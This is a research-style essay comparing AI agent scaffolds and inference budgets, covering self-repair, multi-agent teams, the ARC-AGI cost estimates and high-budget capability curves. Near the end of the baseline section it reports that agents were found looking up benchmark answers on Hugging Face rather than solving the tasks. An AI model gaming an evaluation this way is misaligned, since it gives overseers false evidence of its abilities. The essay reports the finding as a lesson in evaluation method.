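Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. So the lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M, because an agent that has C could write the messages itself and then answer as the team would. But the proof places no limit on how much computation this agent uses, and it assumes that the agent makes perfect use of what it sees. A real model with 1,000 tokens may run out of computation and may use what it sees imperfectly, so experiments are needed to determine which arrangement is better.

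### Gains that shrank

Self-repair resembles Reflexion. The model writes a program, sees the error message from a failed test, explains the fault and writes a corrected version. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) asked whether the model would achieve more by spending the same budget on new programs written from scratch. They counted every program, original or repaired, so n original programs with r repairs each gave a budget of n + nr, and the baseline could write that many new programs. Both methods could use the full set of tests as a checker.

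The gain from self-repair depended on how the budget was split between original programs and repairs. Olausson and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems from introductory to competition level. Generating ten programs and one repair for each, 20 programs in total, succeeded 1.05 times as often as generating 20 programs without repair. Generating two programs and ten repairs for each, 22 in total, succeeded 0.97 times as often as generating 22 without repair. Starting with more varied programs improved the chance that one was close enough to a correct solution for a repair to work.

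The best combination of n and r for GPT-4 on APPS beat fresh sampling by 8%. GPT-3.5 gained very little on APPS as a whole but up to 34% on the competition-level problems. On HumanEval, Code Llama, a weaker model, gained up to 10%, and GPT-3.5 gained up to 3%. These are relative increases, so an 8% gain over a baseline score of 50% would be 4 points. They are also the best results among many combinations, so a user who didn't know the right one in advance could expect less.

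It is hard to predict when self-repair will beat fresh attempts on the same budget. Models repair programs more successfully on easier problems, but a fresh attempt is also more likely to succeed on those. Self-repair seems to be limited largely by how well the model explains the fault. When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the faults, the share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Repair by weaker models also beat fresh sampling at every budget when a stronger model wrote the explanations. But the budget in these comparisons was a number of programs, so it left out the programmers' time and the higher price of the stronger model.

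### Gains that remained

Teams of agents did have an advantage in one experiment, in which Tran and Kiela deliberately damaged the model's input. With Qwen3-30B and a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent did better than the sequential team when the researchers replaced 30% of the input tokens with random ones, but the team did better when they replaced 70%. Masking tokens had a similar effect. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences gave the team no such advantage, so a long or incomplete input wasn't enough by itself to make a team worthwhile. The damage was artificial, and the experiment used one model and one benchmark.

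*ReflexGrad* (2025) reports a small gain over other scaffolds at matched compute. ReflexGrad is an agent that tries to recover from failures within a single attempt. Its developers tested it with an 8-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. It scored 2.7 points higher than LATS, a difference they found unlikely to be due to chance. LATS and the other two matched baselines had no published ALFWorld results, so the developers had to implement all three themselves. With a gain this small, how well they tuned those baselines matters a lot. LATS also may not be a strong baseline, since it lost to a single call on HumanEval.

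The advantage was larger in a test of web agents. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns its successful runs into reusable programs called skills, such as one that searches a shop and filters the results. The agent can build new skills out of old ones, and it trains its underlying model on the successful runs. The paper compares this agent, also called SCAFFOLD, with two others that learn skills, SkillWeaver and SkillRL. All three started from the same model and had the same training tasks and number of rounds of self-improvement.

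He and colleagues counted every individual action, including those inside a skill, because a skill can carry out several clicks and keystrokes at once. A cap on the number of skills used would have given SCAFFOLD more actions than the other methods. The table shows success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites.

| Cap on actions | SkillRL | SCAFFOLD | Lead in points | Ratio |
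|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | 19.8% | 6.6 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 26.4% | 36.9% | 10.5 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 31.6% | 42.7% | 11.1 | 1.35 |

SCAFFOLD leads at every cap, which is good evidence that its advantage doesn't come from extra actions. In percentage points, the unit He and colleagues use for their main results, its lead is narrowest at the tightest cap. They write that the margin is widest there, but that is true only of the ratio. As the cap loosens, the lead over SkillWeaver also grows from 8.3 to 13.6 points, while the ratio falls from 1.72 to 1.47.

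The two descriptions suggest opposite conclusions about when the method is most valuable. Over 1,000 similar tasks, SCAFFOLD would complete 66 more than SkillRL with a cap of 10 actions and 111 more with a cap of 30, so it would help more at the higher cap if the goal is to complete as many tasks as possible. The ratio is larger at the lower cap mainly because SkillRL completes so few tasks there. A report of a gain at equal budgets should give both methods' scores so readers can calculate the comparison they need.

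Extra training doesn't explain the whole advantage either. When He and colleagues trained the same model on its own successful runs for the same number of rounds, but without a skill library, it reached 30.4% on WebArena, 12.3 points less than SCAFFOLD. This trained model is a more informative baseline than the untrained one, which scored between 8% and 17% in ordinary scaffolds.

### Large gains without an equal-budget baseline

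Some of the largest reported differences between scaffolds come from experiments that recorded spending but didn't equalise it. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. He pre-registered the study, publishing his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction. The baseline was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second scaffold had the model write a plan before starting work, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

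The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of the two levels tested. This excludes runs affected by a software fault, which occurred mostly in the two more complex scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The true effect could lie between the two, because the fault unfairly lowered some scores, but excluding the affected runs may remove some of the harder questions. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points at the harder level and 4 at the easier one.

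Several features of the experiment make it hard to attribute these gaps to how the scaffolds are organised. ReAct had a web browser, whereas the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to limit costs, and a separate planning step may help a model more when it can't otherwise reason before acting. Finally, chance alone will usually produce some difference between the highest and lowest of three scores, so small gaps like those for GPT-5.5 are weak evidence of any effect. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but at the harder level Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the smaller Claude models did.

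*GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) measured both the gain and the cost of a scaffold on the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In the scaffold, one copy of a model acts as manager and assigns tasks to other copies. Each copy starts afresh and reads a plan, notes and the current program from shared files. The work can take up to ten rounds, and for 73 of the problems the scaffold also runs the program on public tests and reports the result to the manager. The baseline was a single call to the same model. The table gives the average score over five passes through the problems and the cost of one pass.

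| Model | Single call | With manager | Cost, single call | Cost, with manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | $18.95 | $47.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | $0.41 | $1.50 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | $2.73 | $5.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | $3.41 | $11.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | $3.46 | $15.43 |

The manager raised every model's score, by 3.6 to 25.6 points, and multiplied the cost by 2.1 to 4.5. Gao and colleagues say they did not attempt a comparison at equal tokens. For the price of one pass with the manager, Luna could have tried every problem three times, but its score with three tries is unknown. If Luna always failed on the same problems, retrying would leave it at 70.4%. If it had a 70.4% chance on every problem and a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, three tries would solve about 97%. Luna scored 81.2%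 with the manager, which is between these extremes, so at equal budget the manager could do better or worse than retrying.

Gao and colleagues partly answered this question for Qwen3.8-27B by also running the single call with a limit of 250,000 output tokens instead of 128,000. The cost rose from $18.95 to $26.95 and the score from 66.8% to 70.0%, so letting the model write for longer helped far less than adding the manager. But in some calls the model had got stuck, and in one it repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. Restarting those calls might have fixed them for far less than the cost of a manager. With the 128,000-token limit, 35 of the 500 single calls produced no program. The manager solved 28 of those cases, which accounts for 5.6 of the 25.6 points it added.

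### Higher scores at lower cost

If an enhancement raises the score and costs less, we don't need an equal-budget test to show that it is worth using, as long as the one-time cost is small or shared over enough tasks. A good plan can save money by preventing wasted steps. In Starace's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold was the cheapest of the 15 combinations at both levels and the most accurate at the harder one. Across the experiment, the structured scaffolds made fewer tool calls than ReAct, and at the harder level they recovered from mistakes more often.

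SCAFFOLD also used fewer tokens at run time. He and colleagues report 79,000 per successful task, compared with 118,000 for SkillWeaver and 224,000 for the same model in ReAct. Calling a skill replaces several decisions, each of which requires the model to process a screenshot, the page's structure and the history. These figures cover only successful tasks, and building the skills is a one-time step that takes about 500 calls to a stronger model plus repeated training. The paper gives two figures for the computing time that differ by a factor of eight: nearly 36 hours on eight A100 chips, and about 36 chip-hours in total.

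Kapoor and colleagues calculated how many tasks an agent must run before the money spent on optimizing its prompt is recovered. They measured how often an agent found all the Wikipedia articles needed to answer questions from HotPotQA, each of which requires more than one article. DSPy, a tool that automatically improves prompts, raised a GPT-3.5 agent's success rate from 43.6% to 47.0% by adding solved examples, but quadrupled its running cost. Kapoor and colleagues then searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. Their agent scored 50.9% and cost 17 cents per 100 questions, compared with 38 cents for the DSPy version. The search cost $2.71 and DSPy's preparation cost 3 cents, so DSPy would still be cheaper overall for a user with fewer than about 1,275 questions.

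Running a model with the manager in *GVS5H* costs more than a single call to the same model but can cost less than a single call to a more expensive one. Luna with a manager scored 81.2% for $1.50, while a single call to Terra scored 80.8% for $3.41. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a manager scored 93.0% for $5.76, and a single call to Claude Fable 5 scored 90.4% for $61.11, although that difference in score could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues didn't run Fable 5 with a manager.

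Expensive models often score only slightly higher than cheap ones. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The leaderboard publishes separate Pareto frontiers for tokens and dollars. At September 2025 prices, an input token cost 150 times as much with Claude Opus 4.1 as with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

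### Choosing a strong baseline

One objection to equal budgets is that they are unfair to methods with high overhead. A team has to spend tokens on a planner, several workers and a judge before it can produce an answer, while a single agent can start reasoning at once. Tran and Kiela's results partly support this objection. At 1,000 thinking tokens, the ensemble trailed the single agent by 8.5 points, because each worker had only a fraction of the budget. At 10,000 tokens it trailed by 0.6 points. An evaluator who tested only the smaller budget would have badly underestimated the ensemble. SCAFFOLD's lead in points also grew as the cap rose.

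The remedy is to test at a budget large enough for the complex method, but the baseline must then be allowed to use that budget as well as it can. Doing more of the same is often a poor use of it. The single agent in Tran and Kiela's experiment gained only 0.8 points when its budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. In the leaderboard study, Kapoor and colleagues found that setting a model to reason more reduced accuracy in most runs. A scaffold that beats a baseline of this kind may have won only because the baseline used its budget poorly. Warming is a better baseline because it uses the extra calls to try something different and stops when it succeeds.

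The complex method also needs careful tuning. If Olausson and colleagues had tested only two original programs with ten repairs each, they would have concluded that self-repair was harmful, but a different division of almost the same budget made it helpful. Researchers usually put much more effort into tuning their own method than the baseline. In a fair comparison, researchers tune both methods a similar amount, on problems that don't appear in the final test, and count the expense as a one-time cost.

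The best baseline also depends on how answers can be checked. Retry and warming worked on HumanEval because every problem came with example tests. A user with a GAIA question has no such tests and would have to use voting or ask the model to choose among its own answers. If a scaffold can run tests, as the one in *GVS5H* can, the baseline should be able to run them too. Otherwise the comparison measures the combined value of the tests and the scaffold.

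Whether the baseline may switch to another model depends on the purpose of the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between researchers, who want to know what caused an improvement, and developers choosing a system for a product. Researchers should keep the model the same, because otherwise they can't separate its effect from the scaffold's. Developers have no reason to do so. In Gao and colleagues' data, Terra with a manager scored 88.0% for $11.71, but a single call to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.4% for $3.46. The manager improved Terra, but a developer who could switch models would have got about the same score for less than a third of the price.

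Even a well-chosen baseline with the right budget can't reveal every false gain. In their leaderboard's logs, Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold for TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, contained leaked benchmark data, and they removed the scaffold's results. They also found agents searching for a benchmark's answers on the website Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Finding such problems requires reading the agents' logs as well as comparing their scores and costs.

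## What did the high-compute ARC-AGI runs show?

Most of the systems described so far cost between a fraction of a cent and a few dollars a task. In December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3-preview model at two spending levels. The higher level used about 170 times as many tokens as the lower and cost thousands of dollars a task.

ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Each puzzle in the first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, different for each puzzle, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the rule is to draw a line between single blue squares and turn every rectangle that the line crosses blue. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second benchmark, the puzzles require only basic concepts such as counting and symmetry,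 and no language or factual knowledge.

### Six samples or 1,024

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 unpublished "semi-private" puzzles. A sample is one independent run of the model on a puzzle. The dollar figures are the page's current estimates.

| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
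| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Total cost | $2,680 | $456,000 |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize labels the cheaper run "high efficiency" and the expensive one "low efficiency", so "high" in its table means low compute.

The expensive run solved 11.8 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Using 170 times the tokens roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

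Both runs work out to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so all the extra money in the expensive run went on more parallel samples rather than longer reasoning. This helps explain why the time per puzzle rose less than 11-fold.

ARC Prize speculated that o3-preview searched among possible chains of thought, guided by a second model that evaluated them. *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an Interconnects newsletter article, proposed the simpler explanation that the system took a majority vote among separate answers. It noted that a single chain of thought could plausibly be about 55,000 tokens long, so search isn't needed to explain the token counts. If this explanation is right, many more samples would probably have added little, because as the number of samples grows, a vote settles on the model's most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong.

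The 11.8-point difference between the runs is a fair measure of what the extra samples added, because both runs used the same model. The 75.7% score is harder to interpret because OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, had scored 32% at its high setting. The improvement over o1 could have come from a better model, practice on ARC puzzles, extra spending, or all three.

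In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord objects that nobody published results for o1 and o3-preview at the same inference cost. The cheaper o3-preview run used more than ten times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the expensive run more than 1,000 times as much. Ord thought o3-preview probably did perform better for a given cost, but that the published results were only weak evidence of this.

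The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI hadn't trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, had tuned it for chat and other products, and didn't offer users as much compute as o3-preview had used. The released model scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

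At the high setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because earlier answers were more often right and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that cheaper models also failed. A later table in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* gives a score of 60.8% for the high setting. Scoring only the finished runs would have overestimated the benefit of more reasoning by about 20 points.

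### Three prices for the same tokens

OpenAI never set a price for o3-preview, so ARC Prize used another model's price, and it changed its choice twice. The table multiplies the token counts by each price.

| Date of estimate | Model whose price was used | Price per million tokens | 6 samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
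| March 2025 | o1-pro | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize at first gave no cost for the expensive run. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, made a rough estimate from the cheaper run, which cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize had reported that the expensive run used 172 times as much compute, so Willison multiplied the cost by 172 and got about $1.15 million, or $2,900 a puzzle.

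In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, which it considered a reasonable proxy, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Willison (2025) had recently paid 89 cents for an o1-pro reply of 1,459 tokens, or about $600 per million tokens. Ord (2025) noted that the estimate for the cheaper run had risen from $20 to $200 a puzzle, and the estimate for the expensive run presumably from $3,000 to $30,000. Many people had told him that the price would soon come down. The estimates fell by a factor of 7.5 in December 2025, but again only because ARC Prize had chosen a different model's price, and the number of tokens stayed the same throughout.

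ARC Prize seems to have missed one row when it last revised its table. The row still lists $66,772 for the six-sample run on the public puzzles, exactly ten times the cost that Willison recorded. That run used 111 million tokens, which would cost $8,880 at $80 per million.

The choice of price also affects whether o3-preview qualified for the leaderboard. Interconnects quotes the original rule, which allowed $10,000 for 500 puzzles (400 public and 100 semi-private). The six-sample runs on both sets used 144.5 million tokens, which would cost about $8,700 at the first price, $86,700 at the second and $11,600 at the third. They therefore met the limit only at the first price, which was in use when ARC Prize accepted the score. The 1,024-sample runs exceeded the limit at every price.

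The cost estimate used for o3 also affects how it compares with other systems. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* reported that Berman's scaffold scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 a puzzle, and called it 25 times more efficient than o3, based on the $200 estimate. At the current estimate of about $27, his scaffold cost only about a third as much as o3.

### Cost rules and scaffolds on ARC-AGI-2

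After the o3-preview test, ARC Prize required everyone to report cost alongside performance. "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science," it wrote in its mid-2025 comparison of reasoning systems. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and, according to its notes, includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Entrants in the separate competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, were limited to $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

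ARC-AGI-2, launched in March 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. The released o3 scored 2.9% on it at medium reasoning, for $2.52 a puzzle. Much of the later progress came from a kind of scaffold that Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call a "refinement loop". It uses the examples that come with every puzzle as a partial check. The model proposes a rule, the scaffold tries it on the example grids, and the model revises the rule based on the errors. The check is partial because a wrong rule can fit every example and still fail on the new grid.

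Jeremy Berman's scaffold has the model write rules in plain English, which other copies of the model then carry out. Eric Pang's has it write Python programs and build up a library of reusable parts. Imbue (2026) also uses programs, and shows the model an accuracy score and a picture of each output grid with the wrong cells highlighted. Because the benchmark allows two attempts, Imbue's scaffold submits the two best-scoring answers that differ from each other.

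The table compares some of these scaffolds with the models they use. The figures come from Kellogg (2025), Berman and ARC Prize (2025).

| Scaffold and model | Benchmark | Model alone | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman, Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-1 | 66.7% at $1.01 | 79.6% at $8.42 |
| Pang, Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16.0% at $2.17 | 26.0% at $3.97 |
| Berman, Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16.0% at $2.17 | 29.4%, at a higher cost than Pang's |
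| Poetiq, Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% at $0.81 | 54% at $31 |

Pang's scaffold less than doubled the cost, and each additional solved puzzle cost about $18. The company Poetiq raised the score by more than twice as many points as Pang's scaffold did but multiplied the cost by 38, so each additional puzzle cost about $131. Both figures are far below the $38,000 for o3-preview, although the benchmarks and models differ.

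None of these results shows a gain at equal budget, because the model alone was always run on a smaller budget than the scaffold. For Pang's scaffold, we can at least bound what the baseline might have scored with two runs of Grok-4 on every puzzle, which would have cost $4.34. If the runs were independent and a correct answer was always recognized, the score would have been at most about 29%. If the second run succeeded only where the first did, the score would have stayed at 16%. Pang's 26% is towards the upper end of this range, so the scaffold probably, but not certainly, beat simple repetition. Poetiq's scaffold cost as much as 38 runs of Gemini 3 Pro, which is too many for this method to give a useful bound.

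Switching to another model could provide some of Poetiq's gain for less money. Claude Opus 4.5 by itself scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, which was 6.6 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro and cost $1.39 more. Poetiq reported that the two models reached about the same accuracy with its scaffold, but Opus cost around $60 a puzzle, twice as much as Gemini.

ARC Prize reported that an earlier version of Berman's scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on ARC-AGI-1 from 14% to 53.6% in 2024. That is a gain of 39.6 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for Grok-4 a year later, but Grok-4 had less room for improvement. The difference is much smaller when measured by the share of failures the scaffold eliminated, which was 46% for Sonnet and 39% for Grok-4.

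Purpose-built systems could also be very cheap. The winner of the 2025 Kaggle contest scored 24% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle, less than a tenth of what Grok-4 cost by itself. The 20 cents excludes the one-time cost of preparing the system specifically for these puzzles. According to ARC Prize, the refinement scaffolds it was seeing were also domain-specific.

Even unaided models may score higher because they have trained on ARC data. While testing Gemini 3, ARC Prize found that the model's reasoning referred to the colours that ARC puzzles assign to each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. It thought this was raising scores on both benchmarks but couldn't tell by how much.

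### A score that counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with interactive games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the AI system needs a, then

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The Decoder describes h as the result of the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize has since described it as the median among the players who completed the level. The second-best result would be considerably harder to match.

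Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try moves at random until something works. But only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can generate any number of reasoning tokens between moves without lowering its score. It could also simulate the game in its notes and use a lot of compute for planning. The score measures how efficiently a system uses experience of the game, so judging how efficiently it uses money also requires knowing the cost.

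The scaffold had a large effect on scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's Standard scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history ("compaction") instead of deleting old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

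In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, with two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold passes along the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories, as OpenAI's version did in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score and total cost on the semi-private games at each reasoning setting.

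| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Every run with the Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less than every run with the Standard scaffold. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the cases it solved with both scaffolds.

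The table also shows that a higher reasoning setting can cost less. With the adapter, the cost fell at every step up from "none" to "max", and the Standard scaffold was also cheapest at "max". This is probably because a model that reasons more before moving wastes fewer moves, and every move requires another call. All twelve runs cost more than $10,000. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still listed that amount as the limit, even though ARC Prize had decided to publish results from both scaffolds there.

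ARC Prize uses the Standard scaffold to test every developer's model through the same simple interface, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its own developer designed for it. Comparing one model's score on the first with another's score on the second can be misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

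A scaffold built for particular games can also be misleading about a model's general ability. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its hand-made scaffold was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### When score and cost rise together

Rodionov's October 2026 study, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, shows a more ordinary relationship between scaffolds and cost. Besides his baseline and the version told to stop and report difficulties, Rodionov tested two agents with features specific to ARC-AGI-3. One was the stop-and-report version with a script that restarted the game after a loss, so the model no longer had to decide when to restart. The other, a specialised agent from an earlier study, sorted its records by level and attempt and had to keep a written description of how the game worked.

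Neither agent received extra rules or solutions. The general agent already had the information about restarts and could have organised its records the same way.

The table gives the mean score on the 25 public games, with the cost in brackets, in millions of "cost tokens". One output token counts as much as six fresh input tokens or 60 cached ones.

| Model and reasoning setting | Baseline | Stop and report | Scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
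|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% (9.4) | 34.9% (14.2) | 45.9% (42.2) | 53.2% (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5% (16.1) | 52.4% (20.2) | 61.4% (45.5) | 71.1% (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8% (16.3) | 77.3% (16.6) | 84.6% (18.4) | 92.2% (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% (15.3) | 91.0% (18.0) | 93.3% (18.9) | 97.9% (26.3) |

Score and cost rise together along every row, but comparing rows gives a rough idea of what else the money could have bought. With GPT-5.5 at the high setting, scripted restarts raised the score to 45.9% and the cost to 42.2 million. The baseline agent at xhigh scored 50.5% for 16.1 million. With Sol, the baseline at max scored 5 points more than the agent with scripted restarts at xhigh, and it cost less. In both cases, raising the reasoning setting gave a higher score at a lower cost than adding scripted restarts.

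This alternative isn't available at Sol's max setting, because there is no higher setting. At max, the specialised agent scored 8.3 points more than the baseline and used 72% more cost tokens. The baseline might have improved with the extra tokens, for example by playing each game again, but the experiment didn't test this.

The cost of the same scaffold also depended on the model. Adding scripted restarts to the stop-and-report agent roughly tripled its cost with GPT-5.5 at high but raised it by only 11% with Sol at xhigh.

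The stop-and-report instruction was less useful outside ARC-AGI-3. On AGI Maze, a set of labyrinth games, it raised the score in seven of eight comparisons and the cost in all eight. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

Extra spending didn't always help in the AGI Maze experiment. In another part of it, Rodionov had the agents play seven tutorial mazes, with the map visible, before the maze that counted. With GPT-5.5 at high, the tutorials raised the baseline's cost from 14.1 to 21.7 million cost tokens but lowered its score from 50.9% to 46.7%. Both versions of the agent did worse after the tutorials at both of GPT-5.5's settings. With Sol at xhigh, the tutorials raised the two versions' scores by 2.3 and 2.4 points, but at 2.5 to 3.5 times the cost.

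## Is one fixed budget enough, or is a curve needed?

Giving two systems the same budget avoids crediting a method for gains that came from extra spending. But a small shared budget can underrate a system that would improve with a larger one. Suppose system A solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks with 1 million tokens per task and 42% with 20 million, while system B solves 35% and 60%. A leads by 5 percentage points at 1 million tokens, but B leads by 18 at 20 million.

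A capability curve, which plots a system's score against its budget, would show both results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, considers a single score sufficient if the curve flattens at a fairly low budget, but not if the score keeps rising at high budgets. An evaluator has to measure at least part of the curve to find out which happens.

### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

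McFadyen and colleagues measured such curves for 12 models. They ran six of these, three successive versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and general academic knowledge. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused AISI's earlier results, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

Every model in the main experiment used the same simple ReAct scaffold, which had two features that helped the model use a large budget. The scaffold compacted the history into a summary when it passed 130,000 tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. If the model gave three equivalent answers in a row, a second model ended the attempt. Otherwise the attempt ran until the budget ran out or, in the condition with feedback, until the model gave a correct answer. Each model made five attempts at each task in each condition.

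The table shows how many points the models gained, on average, between the largest budget in common use and the cap in this study. All budgets are per attempt.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
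| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With both conditions combined, the gain was about 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, about 1 on TerminalBench, and close to zero on the other two. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues report that gain as 11.7 plus or minus 11.0.

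The two cybersecurity benchmarks had higher caps. One has 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and it allows up to 50 million tokens per task. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and allows up to 100 million tokens. Scores on the capture-the-flag tasks were still rising at the cap for all ten models.

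In all these results, an attempt counts as a success from the moment the model first submits a correct answer, even if it later replaces it with a wrong one. The curves therefore can't fall, and the figures without feedback are too optimistic for a user who can't tell which submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it.

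Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting more than once raised the score there by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. But a person with a hard academic question rarely has a way to check answers, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use.

### A gain of 25% or of 1 point

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The paper's gains on the same two benchmarks are only 1.3 and 0.3 points because it starts from the top of the usual range, at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement happens below those budgets.

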